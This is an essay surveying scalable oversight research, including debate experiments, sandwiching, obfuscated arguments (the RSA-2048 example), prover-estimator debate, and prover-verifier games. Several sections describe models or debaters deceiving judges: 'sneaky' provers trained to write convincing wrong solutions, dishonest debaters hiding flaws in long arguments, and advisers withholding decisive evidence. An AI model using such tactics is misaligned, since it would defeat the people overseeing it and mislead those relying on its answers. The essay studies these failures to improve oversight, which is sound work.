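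In biology, a reader can often rerun an analysis of public data in hours, but repeating an experiment with living cells or animals may take weeks or years. Rerunning the analysis can't replace repeating the experiment, because the analysis can be correct even if the experiment was faulty.

Medicine usually gives the slowest and most expensive feedback. Suppose a new drug reduces the risk of a heart attack over five years from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers have to follow two groups of about 3,200 people each for five years. A doctor who has to decide sooner can look at blood tests or results for similar drugs, but a drug can improve a test result without preventing heart attacks.

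## Getting a sound judgement from someone who cannot check the work

Editors, managers and officials often have to act on technical work they can't check. They may have conflicting reports from two specialists or two language models, and no time to learn the subject.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can ever have good reason to trust one expert over another. He thought this was difficult but sometimes possible, and discussed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and past record. He was writing about people, and some of this evidence is worth very little when the "experts" are copies of one model or models with similar training.

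### Choosing between experts who may be copies

A novice usually can't judge the premises of an expert's argument, but can watch how experts argue with each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman treats that as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first has greater expertise. He warned against relying on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. A language model can produce a fluent reply to any objection, so a reply means little, and a contradiction or a withdrawn claim is more informative.

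Copied opinions cause the most trouble when people treat agreement as evidence. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion, however many followers there are.

Goldman showed that a follower's agreement can add nothing even when the follower isn't perfectly loyal. Someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time adds nothing if that figure is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. A second run of the same model may add only slightly more. Suppose the first run's approval raises the chance that a proof is correct from 50% to 75%. Approval from an equally good judge whose mistakes are independent would then raise it to 90%. But if a second run approves 98% of the correct proofs that the first approved, and 95% of the wrong ones, its approval raises the chance to only 76%.

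A second expert's opinion adds evidence if the expert reached it independently or looked for objections that the first had not considered. A small group of experts who work independently can therefore provide stronger evidence than a larger group who follow one leader. A separate calculation or a formal proof provides an independent check on a model's proof, but another model trained on much the same text may not.

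Each expert also needs some skill. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a test in which 15 experienced practitioners predicted the results of 50 experiments, each comparing two versions of a product. Their majority vote was right 24 times. The paper attributes this to errors they all shared, but it is also about the result we would expect if each of them were guessing.

Goldman's third kind of evidence comes from people who can assess the experts. Models are not yet reliable in this role. *Tampered ML* (2026) reports that leading models often missed a planted flaw when asked to compare two research proposals that differed only in that flaw. They favoured specific, openly described procedures even when those procedures contained the flaw. A high rating from another model may therefore reflect the same professional appearance that misleads human readers.

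Signs of bias can help a novice choose between two people with different interests. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Comparing two copies of a model can't reveal bias this way, because they had the same training. A novice can still ask whether the person presenting the result gains from it, as a developer might when announcing its own model's success.

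Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence of all. Only an expert can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the prediction was right. Track records work better for models than for people in one respect, because testers can give a model thousands of questions and every copy shares the same record. That record provides a base rate for new work of the same kind by the same version of the model, but it can't help a novice choose between two copies that disagree.

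### How researchers test supervision by non-experts

AI safety researchers face a version of Goldman's problem. Training on people's ratings can reward answers that only look right, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments. "Scalable oversight" is the search for ways to supervise systems with more expertise than their supervisors.

To test a method for getting sound judgements from non-experts, researchers need reliable answers that the non-experts do not have. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out a design based on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researchers choose a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than specialists. The non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can, without help from the specialists, who score the result at the end.

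If the non-experts' results match what specialists could have achieved, the method may also work on problems too hard for any specialist. This design is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the specialists. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has since applied it to software, with an expert judging how well the final document matches what a non-expert user wanted.

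In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in two important ways. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so no specialists took part. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do in a real case.

### How a debate works

Debate is the best-studied method. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. The version in Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, goes as follows:

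1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and estimates the probability of each.
2. Each of two equally well-informed debaters has to defend one of the answers. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply to the judge and to each other.
4. After each round, the judge updates the probabilities and either continues or stops.
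5. Everyone gets a score based on the judge's final probabilities.

The judge's score rewards honest estimates. A judge who ends with 90% on an answer loses 0.15 points if it is correct and 3.3 if it is wrong. Each extra round deducts 0.05 points, so the judge has a reason to stop once the debate is no longer useful. A debater's score depends on the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer.

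In a debate, each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong.

### Experiments with judges who lacked the knowledge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a topic, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges had no relevant expertise, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic.

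Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four in ten judgements wrong. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be due to an unlucky start.

Combining votes helped more. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves made no further difference. Confidence also helped predict accuracy, since judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, though only about a quarter were that confident.

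Carro and colleagues also used weaker models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but this drop could be due to chance.

They then put seven model judges on a panel, after instructing some to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This fits Goldman's warning about followers and is a reason to collect separate verdicts before any discussion.

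In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary conversation with a model instead of debate. They gave 192 people questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have scored higher by accepting its answers without discussion.

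Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, but they were right more often when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

These results cast doubt on the more encouraging ones from Bowman and colleagues. On exam questions from many subjects, their participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with a model whose own best score was 66%. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on questions where they talked to the model for more than one turn. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops working when the model knows everything the person knows.

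The questions in these experiments were about facts or had a short answer that specialists already knew, and none asked non-experts to judge a research proof. A person with a little general knowledge had a chance of noticing a contradiction, which is much harder in an argument about the Φ⁴₃ measure.

### Experiments with judges who lacked only the text

The most impressive results for debate come from a different kind of test, in which the debaters had read a science fiction story of several thousand words and the judge had not. Debaters could quote short passages, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine.

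Michael and colleagues recruited mostly university debaters, both to debate and to judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters and people as judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Without help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the topic | 41% (debate group), 51% (adviser group) | 49% | 58% |
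| Michael and colleagues | The story | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The judges in the last two rows had enough expertise to answer the questions themselves if they had read the story, and they could understand a quotation as soon as they saw it. But a non-expert who sees a disputed lemma from a proof still doesn't know whether it is true. The 84% and 88% therefore show how well debate brings out hidden evidence, and are a poor guide to how well it makes up for missing knowledge.

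Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes creating a gap like the one between people and much more capable systems as the core difficulty of this research. It also cites two earlier studies in which short debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Debate seems to help partly because an opponent can quote evidence that a single adviser might withhold. In Michael and colleagues' study, single human advisers who had to defend the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, often by leaving out the decisive passage. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, and judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% accurate with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive.

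Judges also made avoidable mistakes. In a quarter of the human debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Style can mislead them too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative presentation shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it.

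Every method becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the judge and the system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. In that comparison, debate did best at a given gap, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate assumes that an honest debater can point to the error in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that this assumption can fail. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was false, though neither knew which step was wrong.

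They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A fast test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime in two steps:

- It has no prime factor up to some large number *X*.
- It has no prime factor above *X*, other than itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but can't say which without factoring the number, and nobody has a practical way to do that. The dishonest debater can object just as vaguely to the honest argument, claiming that the proof that the fast test works must contain an error somewhere, so a judge who can't check either argument hears the same objection from both sides.

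Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to distrust this trick, but their physics examples were harder to recognize because honest arguments were also long and could fail at any step. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

They concluded that a debate is trustworthy only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds despite a few flaws. Many sound expert opinions meet neither condition. A specialist may be rightly confident because of long experience but unable to write out an argument whose every step a layperson can check. A formal proof avoids this problem because the proof assistant's kernel checks every step.

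### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim until the debate reaches one that a person can judge.

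In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can assign each of the two steps about an even chance of being true. The argument needs both steps, so it gives the judge little reason to believe the conclusion. To beat the estimator, the prover must show that one of the estimates is wrong, which requires knowing which side of *X* the factors lie on. The prover can't do this if it has hidden a flaw so well that nobody, including itself, can find it.

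An honest prover may struggle to defend a long argument even when it is sound. If the estimator gives each of 100 steps a 99% chance of being true, and errors are independent, the chance that all the steps hold is only about 37%. It is hard to show that any single estimate should have been 100%. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore depends on a stability assumption, which is that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. A long proof that fails if any step is wrong may be a difficult case.

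The result also assumes that a person can correctly judge the smallest claims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that in real research some of these claims will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment is. Splitting the problem is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. For now, prover–estimator debate is a mathematical result about ideal debaters, and a manager can't rely on it as an established procedure.

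### Training models to write checkable solutions

Another approach is to train the model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. They repeated two stages:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
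2. They trained a larger model, the prover, to convince the verifier. Instructions told it to be either "helpful", with a reward for correct and convincing solutions, or "sneaky", with a reward for wrong and convincing ones.

The verifier learns from the sneaky solutions which mistakes it still misses, so it becomes harder to fool in the next round. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that the improved verifier can tell apart from convincing but incorrect ones.

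For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer. This model was the most accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check but less often correct. They call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

Giving up some accuracy for clarity can be worthwhile if it helps readers catch more mistakes. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, and readers accept 40% of its mistakes. Another is right only 80% of the time, but writes so clearly that readers accept just 10% of its mistakes. If readers also reject 5% of each model's correct solutions, about 95.5% of the solutions they accept from the first model are correct, compared with 97.4% from the second. But they reject more of the second model's output.

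The effect carried over from the small verifier to people. As training went on, human readers judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately, because the flaws in the sneaky ones had become subtler. A clear, well-structured solution is therefore reassuring only if the reader knows what the training rewarded.

The problems were at school level, so these readers had enough knowledge but too little time. Clearer writing would help a specialist referee a research proof, but a non-expert would still need years of study to follow one.

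### A procedure for someone who has to decide

A non-expert should let models find evidence and doubtful points, and leave the verdict to other people or to software. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed them its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Combining human and AI judgements can beat either alone, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) explains that this depends on people and models making different kinds of errors.

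A manager, editor or official can proceed as follows:

1. **Decide how sure you need to be.** Write down the exact claim and what you will do if you accept it. If acting on a wrong result would cost nine times as much as acting on a correct one would gain, you need to be more than 90% sure.
2. **Ask for a check that doesn't depend on trust.** This could be a formal proof, a separate calculation or a measurement. For a formal proof, a specialist still has to confirm that the statement is the one you care about.
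3. **Look up the record.** Find out how often this version of the model has been right on similar problems, according to graders from outside the company that made it. If nobody knows, treat the work as unchecked.
4. **Collect specific objections.** Have other models propose errors and then assess each one separately, as OSVerify does. Let both sides reply at least once before you stop.
5. **Consult two specialists separately.** Give them the work and the objections, but no model's verdict. Ask each to name the most difficult step, say which parts they checked and estimate the chance that the claim is correct. Get both answers in writing before they talk to each other.
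6. **Discount repeated opinions.** Treat several approvals from one model as roughly one approval, and do the same for specialists who relied on the same model or on each other.
7. **Act on what is left.** If a serious objection has no answer that a specialist accepts, postpone the decision or choose an option that you can reverse. An editor can ask the author for a proof of the disputed step, and an engineer can use an older design until someone has tested the new one.
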